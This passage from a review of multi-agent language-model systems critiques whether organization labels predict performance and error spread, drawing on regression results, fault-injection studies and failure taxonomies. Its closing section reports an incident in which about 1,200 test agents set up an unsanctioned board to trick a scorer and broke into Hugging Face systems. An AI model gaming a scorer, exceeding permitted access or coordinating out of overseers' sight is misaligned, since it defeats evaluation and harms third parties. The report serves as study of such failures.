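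If the teams used more computation, their gains on Finance Agent overstate the value of organization. Their losses on PlanCraft would then be more striking, because they did worse even with the extra computation.

### What the regression explains

To predict scores in other cases, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that estimates a system's success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. In simplified form:

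*P* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*I* + *β*₂ log(1 + *T*) + *β*₃ log(1 + *n*) + *β*₄*P*₁ + coordination measures + interactions

*P* is the predicted success rate, *I* an index of the model's capability, *T* the number of tools, *n* the number of agents and *P*₁ the single agent's score. The coordination measures include how many extra turns a team takes and how much its agents' work overlaps. An interaction lets the effect of one factor depend on another, so that extra turns, for example, may do more harm on a task with many tools.

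The usual measure of such an equation is *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the equation explains. Kim and colleagues calculated *R*² by cross-validation, which tests the equation on configurations not used to fit it.

| Predictors, added in turn | First version, four benchmarks | Revision, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability, number of tools, number of agents | 0.283 | 0.360 |
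| Organization labels | 0.430 | – |
| Coordination measures | – | 0.363 |
| Full model | 0.513 | 0.373 |

The revision claims that the full model outperforms one that uses only organization labels, but its tables and appendices don't include a labels-only model. The first version made the same claim and gave 0.43 as the score for labels, but its table lists that figure for a model that also includes capability, tools and agent count. In that version, adding the labels raised *R*² by 0.147, more than all the later additions combined.

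In the revision, each coordination measure has a single value per organization, used for every benchmark. All centralized systems, for example, have an "overhead" of 285%. The measures therefore contain no information about an individual system beyond its label, so adding them to the equation cannot show that measured properties predict performance better than labels do.

In the revision, adding the recoded label to an equation that already includes capability, tools and agent count raises *R*² from 0.360 to 0.363. The interactions and remaining terms bring it to 0.373. Agent count already separates single agents from teams, so the label's small gain reflects only what the type of team adds. Organization may still matter on individual benchmarks, since large gains on one and large losses on another cancel out in an equation that has no term for the benchmark.

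### Picking the best organization

Kim and colleagues report that the equation picks the best organization for 87% of held-out configurations, despite its modest *R*². Both figures can hold because an equation can predict inaccurate scores and still rank the organizations correctly. If it predicts 60% for a centralized team and 50% for a single agent, and the true scores are 40% and 30%, both predictions are 20 points too high, but the centralized team still correctly ranks first.

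According to the revised paper, the 87% comes from cross-validation within benchmarks, so the equation had been fitted to other results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues had described it more broadly in a January 2026 post for Google Research, as the success rate on "unseen tasks". The first version of the paper also reported an *R*² of 0.89 for predictions on a benchmark excluded from the fitting. The revision drops this claim and says that absolute scores on a new benchmark are hard to predict.

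The paper compares the 87% accuracy with random choice, which would be right 20% of the time, and with a model that uses only capability, which was right 54% of the time. A harder comparison would be with always using whatever usually wins on the benchmark. A developer could apply that rule without an equation. On PlanCraft, where every type of team did worse on average than a single agent, the rule would mean using a single agent.

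An appendix to the paper contains a test with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The equation gave the same predictions for all three because they have the same capability index.

| Organization | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralized | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
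| Decentralized | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation ranked the hybrid team first for all three models, and was wrong every time. It also ranked the single agent second, although the single agent did worst with both Gemini models. Kim and colleagues stress that the predictions for teams were off by only 6 points on average. But several of the real differences between organizations are no larger than that, so the predictions aren't accurate enough to choose between them. The test is small, with three models on one benchmark, but it is the only one here that used the equation to pick an organization for models it wasn't fitted to.

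### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks, adding agents brings little benefit or does harm. They call this *capability saturation* and regard it as their most robust finding. It would give developers a simple rule that does not depend on the organization label.

The threshold comes from the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. In the first version, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

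0.063 − 0.408*P*₁

where *P*₁ is measured in standard deviations from its average. The effect falls to zero at 0.063/0.408, or 0.154 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The 0.408 was highly significant in that version. The 0.063 does not appear in the paper's table of significant terms, so the exact position of the threshold is uncertain.

The revision's statistical checks support the finding less than the paper suggests. One check accounts for all 260 results coming from only six benchmarks, and the other accounts for the number of effects tested. The term that passes both is the single agent's score by itself, which mostly reflects that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for a team. The interaction that produces the threshold passes neither check (*p* = 0.105 and *p* = 0.084, against the usual limit of 0.05). Another interaction, between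 the single agent's score and a measure of error, has an effect in the same direction and passes the first check but not the second.

The two benchmarks added in the revision provide a more direct test. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold was correct in 94% of cases on them. Their detailed results yield the same figure if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four designs beats the single agent. This criterion favours teams, because the highest of four uncertain scores tends to be inflated by chance.

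Averaged across the four designs, the teams did worse than the single agent in all nine cases where it scored 45% or more, but better in only six of the nine where it scored less. Chance may exaggerate the teams' losses to high-scoring single agents. A single agent that gets lucky on 20 tasks will score high, and the teams will look worse by comparison even if organization makes no difference.

WorkBench is an exception. The single agent scored 62.9%, well above the threshold, but decentralized teams still gained 6%. The first version of the paper recommends decentralized teams for this kind of task. The safest reading is that a high single-agent score suggests a team may not be worthwhile, though a low score does not guarantee that one will be.

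### Two measures of error amplification

The paper's best-known figures are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. These factors cannot be ratios of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks across the first four benchmarks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

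The first version defined its factor as exactly this ratio of failure rates. The revision distinguishes two measures:

- The *task-level* factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3.
- The *trace-level* factor comes from the text that agents produce as they work. This is the measure with values of 17.2 and 4.4.

The task-level differences in the paper are small. On average, single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent teams on 37.0%, and centralized teams on 46.3%. Independent teams therefore failed 1.18 times as often as single agents (63.0% versus 53.4%), and centralized teams failed 1.01 times as often.

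The two measures can differ this much because many errors in a trace never affect the result. One agent may miscalculate a profit margin that another calculates correctly, or that the final answer doesn't use. The trace-level factor is therefore relevant to someone who reads or reuses the agents' intermediate work, while someone who only wants to know how often a system fails needs the task-level factor.

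The paper also compares factual error rates. Teams whose agents communicate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralized teams are in the first group, yet on another measure they multiply errors by 4.4. Independent teams do worse than centralized ones on every measure, but whether centralized teams do better or worse than a single agent depends on the measure.

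The trace-level factor also does little to predict performance. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues found a significant negative interaction between this factor and the number of tools (*p* = 0.007), which they took as evidence that errors spread further in complex environments. In the revision, the interaction is slightly positive and not significant (*p* = 0.332). Neither factor alone is a reason to expect a particular label to perform well.

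### Different sizes of the same organization

Two systems with the same label can also differ in size. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Sander and colleagues, all the teams worked in sequence with optional loops back to earlier agents, so most surveys would give them the same label. The researchers tested a team of seven agents in addition to the teams of three and five described earlier.

| Agents | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Text written with GPT-5-mini, compared with one agent |
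|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | 2 times |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | 2.4 times |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | 4.2 times |

With GPT-5-mini, the score rose as the team grew to five agents, then fell. Much of the fall came from the benchmark's time limits. Out of 89 tasks per run, a single agent ran out of time on about 3 and the seven-agent team on 50, so the larger team might do better with more time. With GPT-5-nano, team size made almost no difference. Sander and colleagues conclude that a more elaborate organization can help only if the team's model is capable enough.

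GPT-5-nano solved about 10% of the tasks alone and gained nothing from a team. This seems to conflict with the 45% threshold, under which weak single agents should have the most to gain. In the other experiment, the same model gained 30 points on SWE-bench Verified from a centralized team. The two findings are compatible if teams help mainly in a middle range, where the model can do parts of the task but often fails to complete it. Neither experiment tested this directly.

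The comparison favours the teams because they used more computation. The single agent with GPT-5-mini solved 38 of the 89 tasks (43%) in at least one of three runs, more than any team solved in an average run. Three runs would cost more than the five-agent team, and someone would still have to pick the right answer for each task. Even so, repeated attempts by one agent are a serious alternative, and a fair test would give the single agent the team's budget for them.

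Kim and colleagues also tested teams of different sizes, up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. The best size therefore depends on the model, and a label that omits size leaves out a factor that can change the ranking.

### Forecasts from one model under five organizations

Comparisons between organizations often change what the agents know as well as how they work together. For example, a planner with three assistants may do better than a single agent only because it reads more documents. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) try to separate these effects by treating coordination as a separate layer, which specifies who can message whom, who decides, how outputs combine and when work stops. The agents and the information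 available to them belong to other layers, which the experiment holds constant.

The paper tested one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket under five forms of coordination. The model had no web search, and all the questions concerned events decided after its training data ended, so it could not look up or remember the answers. The tools, prompt template and maximum length of each reply stayed the same. Total computation varied, and the paper reports how much each form used.

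The researchers scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. A standard formula, the *Murphy decomposition*, splits it into three parts:

*Brier score* = *reliability* − *resolution* + *uncertainty*

Reliability measures how much the probabilities differ from how often the events occur, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

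Two systems can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Suppose half of 100 events occur. System A forecasts 50% for everything. System B forecasts 90% for 50 events, of which 70% occur, and 10% for the other 50, of which 30% occur.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| System B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

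System B gives likely events higher probabilities than unlikely ones, but its probabilities are too extreme. Adjusting them to 70% and 30% would improve its score to 0.21. No such adjustment would help System A, because its probabilities do not separate likely events from unlikely ones at all. A system's organization might therefore affect the kind of errors it makes even if it does not affect the overall score.

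Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted in advance how each form of coordination would affect reliability and resolution. Three of their five predictions were right, which is weak support because guesses with even odds would get at least three right half the time. Two of the forms gave better value for their cost than the others, but no difference between any two forms remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They present the study as a first trial of the method, not as evidence of general laws. The study shows that when information is held constant, the differences between organizations can be too small to detect with 100 questions.

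### Debate against a single agent

Early papers on teamwork made some of their strongest claims about debate. In the mathematics experiment by Du and colleagues described earlier, a plain majority vote produced about half of debate's gain over a single answer. Debate should therefore be compared with a majority vote among one model's answers, a method called *self-consistency*, rather than with a single answer. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Smit and colleagues found that debate does not reliably beat such methods and that its results depend heavily on the task and the settings. They also cite 2025 work in which Gao and colleagues found that the benefits of teams shrink as the underlying models improve.

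The decentralized teams in Kim and colleagues' own experiment provide a newer test because they debate for three rounds. The table compares these teams with a single agent and with independent teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Debate | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 35% | 61% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| WorkBench | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| PlanCraft | 57% | 33% | 17% |
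| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 49% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | 32% | 35% |

Debate beat the single agent on three benchmarks and lost on three, but the two differed by more than a few points only on Finance Agent and PlanCraft. The paper's efficiency figures imply that debating teams used more tokens than the single agent, so the small gains on BrowseComp-Plus and WorkBench may come from the extra computation.

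Debating teams outperformed independent teams on five of the six benchmarks. Exchanging arguments may have helped, but so may the final vote, which the independent teams do not hold. The case for debate depends on a comparison with independent agents that also vote, which would show how much of the difference comes from the arguments.

### Which claim survives

Kim and colleagues make a claim that would support using labels everywhere, reporting that the ranking of organizations was stable across tasks, with a *Kendall's tau* of 0.89. Kendall's tau is the number of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

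The paper's averages do not fit this figure. On Finance Agent, the four teams ranked, from best to worst, centralized, decentralized, hybrid, independent. On PlanCraft, they ranked hybrid, decentralized, centralized, independent. Three of the six pairs reversed order between the two benchmarks, so tau is 0. Including the single agent, which came last on Finance Agent and first on PlanCraft, lowers tau to −0.4. A developer who chose a centralized team because of the Finance Agent results would have halved the success rate on PlanCraft.

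Labels therefore do not predict performance everywhere, though "independent" is a partial exception. Independent teams were the worst of the four on five benchmarks, and with all three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. They came first on Terminal-Bench, but beat the single agent by only one task in 180. The label is thus a reasonable warning of poor performance, at least for teams that combine their outputs without a vote.

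The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a label predicts performance for a given type of task and model. Teams of every kind did much better on the financial questions and much worse on crafting, and these differences are too large to be due to chance. But they mostly show the effect of using a team at all. The differences between the three communicating designs were usually small, and may come from the designs' decision rules as well as their communication links.

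A developer can check the narrower claim by running a single agent and a candidate team on tasks from the actual application, with equal budgets and enough tasks to detect a difference. If both succeed about half the time, the margin of error on the difference in their success rates is about 31 percentage points with 20 tasks each, 14 points with 100 and 10 points with 190. Giving both systems the same tasks and comparing their results task by task can reduce these margins, but a test of 20 tasks would still miss most of the differences between teams reported here.

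## Whether the organization label predicts how errors spread

Organization labels are poor predictors of a system's average score, but they might still predict how much damage one agent's mistake does. A developer could reasonably expect a mistake to do more harm in a chain of agents than in a system where a supervisor checks the agents' work.

Suppose four agents each write one part of a report. Each makes an error with probability 0.1, and any error that survives spoils the whole report. All four parts are correct with probability 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, so the team fails 34.4% of the time, 3.4 times as often as one agent fails on one part.

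A checker that catches and corrects 70% of errors leaves an error in each part with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The team then fails with probability 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11.5%. The checker would have to catch about 74% of errors to lower the team's failure rate to 10%.

The calculation assumes that the agents err independently and that one surviving error spoils the result. It also assumes that the checker catches every error at the same rate and never damages correct work. The failure rate can be very different under other assumptions. If three agents with the same error rate answer one question and take a majority vote, at least two must be wrong for the team to fail, which happens at most 2.8% of the time. If all four agents always err together, the team fails only 10% of the time, but a checker with the same gap in knowledge may catch nothing.

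The figure of 3.4 also compares a four-part report with one part. A single agent that wrote all four parts with the same error rate would also fail 34.4% of the time, so the higher failure rate in this example comes from the amount of work, not from dividing it among agents.

### A limit on error amplification

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint that applies ideas from cell biology to agent software, proves an upper limit on this ratio. Suppose *n* agents each err with probability *p*. The probability that at least one errs cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts cases with several errors more than once:

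*P*(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *np*

Dividing by *p*, one agent's failure rate, gives a ratio of at most *n*. A checker that catches a share *d* of errors reduces each agent's surviving error rate to *p*(1 − *d*), so the limit becomes *n*(1 − *d*). For the four report writers, the actual ratio is 3.4 without a checker, against a limit of 4, and 1.15 with one, against a limit of 1.2. The exact formula requires independent errors, but the limit holds even if errors tend to occur together.

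Kim and colleagues tested independent teams with three working agents, so the ratio could not exceed 3 under this model. Their trace-level factor of 17.2 must instead measure the extra computational work that coordination failures cause. That work has no such limit, because agents can spend any number of steps on the consequences of one mistake. Banu also warns against treating 17.2 as a value of this ratio.

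The 17.2 figure cannot mean that errors pass from agent to agent, because agents in an independent team never exchange messages. One agent's mistake can enter the final result but not another agent's work.

Banu applies the lower limit, *n*(1 − *d*), to centralized systems because their hub receives every worker's output. But a hub that only relays messages catches no errors, so its *d* is 0. A chain that ends with a good tester may have a high *d*. The organization label predicts the failure rate only if it also indicates how well the system checks its work.

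### Faulty agents

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents*, tested six existing systems, two labeled "hierarchical", two "flat" and two "linear". They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its profile so that it would make subtle errors on purpose or by intercepting its messages and having a language model insert errors. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts was better.

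In the version published in 2025, average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. These drops are averaged over both methods and over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Most of the scores measure accuracy, but the translation score is a quality rating.

The 2024 version used only GPT-3.5 and reported relative losses of 23.6% for hierarchical systems and 46.4% and 49.8% for the other two types. Its smallest loss, 23.6%, is easy to confuse with the other version's largest loss, 23.7 points.

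Each average covers only one or two systems. Two of the six, Self-collaboration and SPP, ran only on programming, so for the other tasks the linear result comes from MetaGPT alone and the flat result from CAMEL alone. SPP is one model playing three personas, so it may not be a multi-agent system. The "hierarchical" systems were AgentVerse and MAD, and in MAD two debaters argue before a judge.

The table below shows the percentage of programming problems that each system solved with GPT-3.5. The researchers inserted errors into the faulty agent's messages. Syntax errors break the rules of the programming language, while errors of meaning leave the code valid but make it do the wrong thing.

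| System | Label | No inserted errors | Errors of meaning | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| CAMEL | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

MetaGPT and AgentVerse each lost 23.2 points with semantic errors, although one is linear and the other hierarchical. With syntax errors, the linear systems lost about 11 points on average and the hierarchical ones about 12, so the hierarchical advantage disappeared. Self-collaboration lost almost nothing because it runs its code through an external compiler, which finds syntax errors even if the agents miss them.

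MAD's score rose with inserted syntax errors. Huang and colleagues describe one way this can happen. One agent notices the inserted error and asks another to correct it, and the second agent also fixes an older error while rewriting the code.

The ranking also depends on who assigns the labels. Tran and colleagues call CAMEL hierarchical and a debate before a judge decentralized. If CAMEL and MAD swapped labels to match that classification, errors of meaning would lower scores by about 19 points in the flat systems and about 28 in the hierarchical ones, making the flat systems look more robust.

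The main experiments corrupted agents that did the work rather than agents that directed it. When the researchers tested both kinds in MetaGPT, the system scored 26.8% with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. In AgentVerse, they rewrote two agents' profiles at once on the mathematics task. The system scored 14% with a faulty solver and critic, but only 2% with a faulty solver and planner. So a hierarchy may contain a worker's mistake well and still be vulnerable to a mistake at the top.

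Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical advantage to a higher-level agent that compares several versions of an answer. To test this more directly, they built two four-agent systems for mathematics. The score of a star with a leader fell from 36% to 30% with a rewritten profile and to 28% with inserted errors. The score of a complete graph fell from 28% to 20% and 16%, respectively. But the test had only 50 questions, so the two systems' losses differed by just one or two questions.

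The evidence for adding checks is better. The researchers told every agent in Self-collaboration to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that corrected messages between agents. The score rose from 43.3% to 75.0% under one kind of fault and from 40.9% to 73.8% under the other, close to the original 76.2%. The system kept its linear sequence of roles, so the label alone would not have predicted this improvement.

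Checks that rely on reading can fail too. In one example, agents in all six systems accepted faulty code when it included a comment that the bug had been corrected. A test that runs the code would not depend on the comment.

### Lost and damaged messages

An agent can do its work correctly and still cause a failure if its message does not arrive intact. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this problem in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and code repair. They built three systems with AutoGen:

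- *Sequential*: a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the decision.
- *Flat*: the same chain, with an extra branch that takes the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent.
- *Hierarchical*: a supervisor gives the task to a worker, receives its evidence, checks it and makes the decision.

The researchers made messages disappear, arrive too late, lose part of their content or carry outdated or altered information. With these faults, the flat system succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential system and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

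The extra branch explains nearly all of this difference. When the message carrying the worker's evidence was lost, the flat system's success rate was about 67 percentage points higher than the others'. When that message was corrupted, the difference was about 42 points. But when the fault affected the request to the worker or the results from its tools, the systems differed by less than one point. In those cases the worker had no sound evidence to send along either path.

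The 53.0% also depends on which faults the researchers chose. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the evidence message, where the branch could help because it carried an unaffected copy. In a follow-up with 18 runs per condition, the flat system succeeded in every run when the fault did not affect the branch and in none when it affected every path. A second path therefore protects against faults on the first, but not against a network failure that disables both.

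The test of success was also strict. On some tasks, a correct answer counted as a failure if the expected evidence had not arrived. One run failed despite a correct final answer because the verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing. This standard suits work that needs an audit trail, but it makes the near-total failure of the systems with one path less surprising.

A system can sometimes replace lost information without a second path. In the administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical systems never succeeded after losing the final evidence message. After losing a tool result earlier in the task, they succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs, depending on the model and system, because the worker could often look at the page again. In 110 such runs with one model, a later copy of the data arrived in 82, and 74 of these succeeded. All 28 runs without a later copy failed.

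In a separate test, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for those two faults. A sequential system with ordinary resending could therefore avoid much of the loss in the main experiment.

In a matched set of faulty runs, switching models recovered 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat system recovered 19.3% to 27.0%. The path information takes can thus matter more than the choice of model when messages are unreliable.

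### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues call a failure *silent* if the system carries on after a fault without an immediate rejection or stop and later fails the task. Silent failures made up 51.6% of the flat system's remaining failures, compared with less than 19% for the other two. The flat system's share was higher because the branch mostly prevented failures that someone would have noticed anyway, while the number of silent failures hardly changed. In 100 comparable runs, the sequential system would fail about 95 times, 18 of them silently, and the flat system about 32 times, 17 of them silently.

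Nearly all the remaining silent failures came from incomplete or altered messages. The next agent can read such a message and continue, but a message that never arrives usually stops the work. A developer who adds a second path should therefore also check that each message contains the evidence the next step needs.

Errors can spread even in runs that succeed. In one follow-up test, the flat system completed every task despite the faults, but an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of the runs. Checking the evidence removed these mistakes without changing the success rate, so measuring only final answers would have shown no benefit.

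### Why the rankings reverse

Hierarchical systems were the most robust in one set of experiments and among the least robust in the other. The two sets used different faults and applied the same labels to different systems.

| | Faulty agents | Faulty messages |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | An agent writes something false | A sound message fails on its way |
| "Hierarchical" system | A judge with two debaters, or AgentVerse | A supervisor with one worker |
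| "Flat" system | Agents in two-way conversation, or one model with several personas | A chain with an extra branch |
| Most robust label | Hierarchical | Flat |
| Main protection | An agent compares several answers | The evidence has a second path |

The two kinds of protection do not replace each other. If the worker in Zhou and colleagues' flat system wrote false evidence, the branch would not help, because both paths would carry that evidence. If a message from one debater in MAD disappeared, the judge could still use the other debater's answer. The supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical system has only one worker, so it has no second answer to compare and no other source if the evidence is lost.

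The type of task matters even within one system, so no single robustness score for "flat" could describe both shopping and code repair. With altered evidence, the flat system failed 99.6% of the shopping tasks but 3.1% of the code-repair tasks. With incomplete evidence, it failed 53.0% of the shopping tasks and every code-repair task.

A developer can learn more by asking who would notice if an important piece of information were wrong, and where the system could get another copy. In the Gomoku job, the tester can notice that the coder left out diagonal wins. If the tester's report fails to reach the coder, a copy in the shared folder would let the work continue. Neither protection depends on whether a survey calls the team a chain or a hierarchy.

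### Failures in recorded runs

The experiments above introduced faults on purpose. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead studied failures that occurred naturally. They collected more than 1,600 traces, or detailed records of runs, from seven frameworks, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, on tasks such as programming, mathematics and more general work.

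Expert annotators helped develop the classification from 150 of these traces. It has 14 failure modes in three categories:

- *System design issues* include disobeying the task specification and losing the conversation history.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* includes ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification.
- *Task verification* covers missing or inadequate checks of the result.

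The human annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. But according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labeled the full collection, so the annotators' agreement does not by itself show that every label is accurate.

The language-model judges in *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed, even with the same inputs and definitions. This is a reason for caution, but the judges saw only the final response and the correct answer, which makes a cause harder to identify than from a full trace.

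*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a set of just over 200 traces in which 41.8% of failures were specification issues, 36.9% were inter-agent misalignment and 21.3% were task verification issues. The first two add up to the 79% that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a classification of failures, because this scheme counts ignoring a clear instruction as a specification failure, even though a better model might have followed it.

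Some of the 14 failure modes depend on structure. An agent can ignore another agent's input only if it receives some, so this failure cannot occur among workers that never exchange messages. An agent in a one-way chain cannot ask for clarification, because it has no link back to someone who can answer. But disobeying the task specification requires only one agent.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies three more failure modes that depend on a shared process: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps. It argues that these do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. The argument is convincing for restarting a shared conversation but less so for repeating steps, since one agent can repeat a step in its own loop. It also finds failures that match none of the 14 modes, such as not discovering that another party's agent has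 a needed skill.

Structure therefore helps determine which failures are possible, but this does not show how often they will happen. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov similarly criticize the classification because a developer cannot use it to predict from a system's design which of the 14 modes is most likely. A proper test would give the same agents the same tasks, change only the links between agents or the decision rule, and count each kind of failure. The seven frameworks cannot be compared this way because their roles and prompts also differ. Sorting their traces by organization label would not help either, since surveys give systems such as ChatDev conflicting labels.

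## Designed organization and organization in operation

The labels compared so far describe how a developer connects the agents before a run. During the run, the agents may use those links very unevenly, change them, or find ways to communicate that the developer never provided. A label based on the design can therefore become wrong as the run proceeds.

### Static and dynamic structures

Tran and colleagues distinguish *static* coordination, in which the designer fixes the channels between agents in advance, from *dynamic* coordination, in which the system sets up or changes channels as the work proceeds. Zhu and colleagues' survey of orchestration adds adaptivity to centralized, decentralized and hierarchical structures. An adaptive system still has some structure at any given moment, so adaptivity does not replace those labels. A description of a team that starts as a star and ends as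 a complete graph should include both structures and what makes the team switch.

DyLAN, which arranges agents in layers and uses a ranker to deactivate the weak ones, changes the links between them during a run. Suppose four agents, A to D, work on a mathematics question, and each layer is one round of answers.

1. All four agents answer separately.
2. Each agent reads the other three answers and writes a new one. Messages now travel between 12 ordered pairs of agents (4 × 3).
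3. The ranker compares the new answers and deactivates C and D.
4. A and B continue alone, which leaves two ordered pairs, A to B and B to A.

The structure shrinks from a complete graph of four agents to a single pair, but the designer knows every structure that could result. Four agents can form only six pairs, so a safety reviewer could examine all six before the run. This kind of dynamic coordination is still designed organization because the designer chose both the possible links and the rule that removes them.

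Tran and colleagues also list self-organization as a strength of multi-agent systems. Self-organizing agents can divide labour and resolve conflicts by rules that emerge from their behaviour, so a reviewer cannot list the outcomes in advance.

### How evenly agents use the links they have

Agents can develop an informal organization without changing any links. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents under seven communication structures: chain, star, tree, hierarchical, fully connected, sparse mesh and a design called "dynamic reputation". All agents in a run had the same model, prompt and tools, so none started with an advantage in ability. The tasks came from existing benchmarks for coding, planning, reasoning and question answering.

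The researchers traced influence through *claims*, the intermediate outputs that agents produce. Each claim records which earlier claims it refers to. Suppose one agent writes that a company's costs fell, another revises the figure, a third contradicts it and a fourth merges the two versions. These four claims form a *cascade* because they all go back to the same starting claim. Counting each agent's claims in each cascade shows how evenly the agents contributed.

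The agents contributed unevenly, and more so in larger groups. In the largest groups, the busiest tenth of the active agents did up to about 34% of the work, 24 percentage points more than an equal share. Some of this gap would arise by chance. If agents wrote an average of five claims each and chance alone decided who wrote each one, the busiest tenth would still write about 18%. The measure also counts how much an agent writes, which is not quite the same as its influence.

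Venkatesh and Cui explain the rest by reinforcement, in which claims that have already attracted responses attract more. In their model, the probability that an agent picks claim *i* to work on next is

*P*(*i*) = *x*ᵢ^*β* / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ^*β*

where *x*ᵢ is the number of earlier responses to the claim and *β* is the strength of reinforcement. If one claim has four responses and another has one, an agent picks the first with probability 50% when *β* is 0, 80% when it is 1 and 94% when it is 2. An early lead can therefore grow even if the leading claim is no better than the others.

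The assigned structure seems to have changed how unequally work was distributed, but not whether inequality appeared. Very large cascades occurred under every structure reported. Reinforcement was stronger in stars and fully connected groups than in trees and chains, and work was more concentrated where reinforcement was stronger. A fully connected group, which most surveys call decentralized, would therefore be more unequal in practice than a chain.

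The paper's fitted exponents give reason to doubt the size of these differences. The paper reports an exponent for each structure in 16 combinations of event and task, and a lower exponent means that large cascades were more common. In all 16, the exponent is lower than the chain's by exactly 0.10 for the hierarchy, 0.16 for the star and 0.30 for the mesh. The paper presents these values as separate fits, but separate fits to noisy data would almost never produce the same differences to two decimal places 16 times. The comparison between structures needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it.

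### An organization that nobody designed

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. That report and OpenAI's own technical report appeared on the same day in August.

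OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone in a separate environment. Its models can also work in teams through an official tool that lets an agent start a small number of subagents and give them tasks. The agents in the incident had separate tasks and communicated outside that tool.

On July 8, one agent posted a request for help on a service the other agents could also use. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Nearly all ran on one internal research model, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

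The agents had a common interest, although nobody had given them a common goal. Many had a task that was impossible by the permitted method, and they were looking for a general way to trick the automatic scorer. OpenAI found that 22% of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents using the board soon divided the work among themselves. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which delegated parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 but only 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. During the attack, agents specialized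 in "lanes", and several coordinators assigned agents to them.

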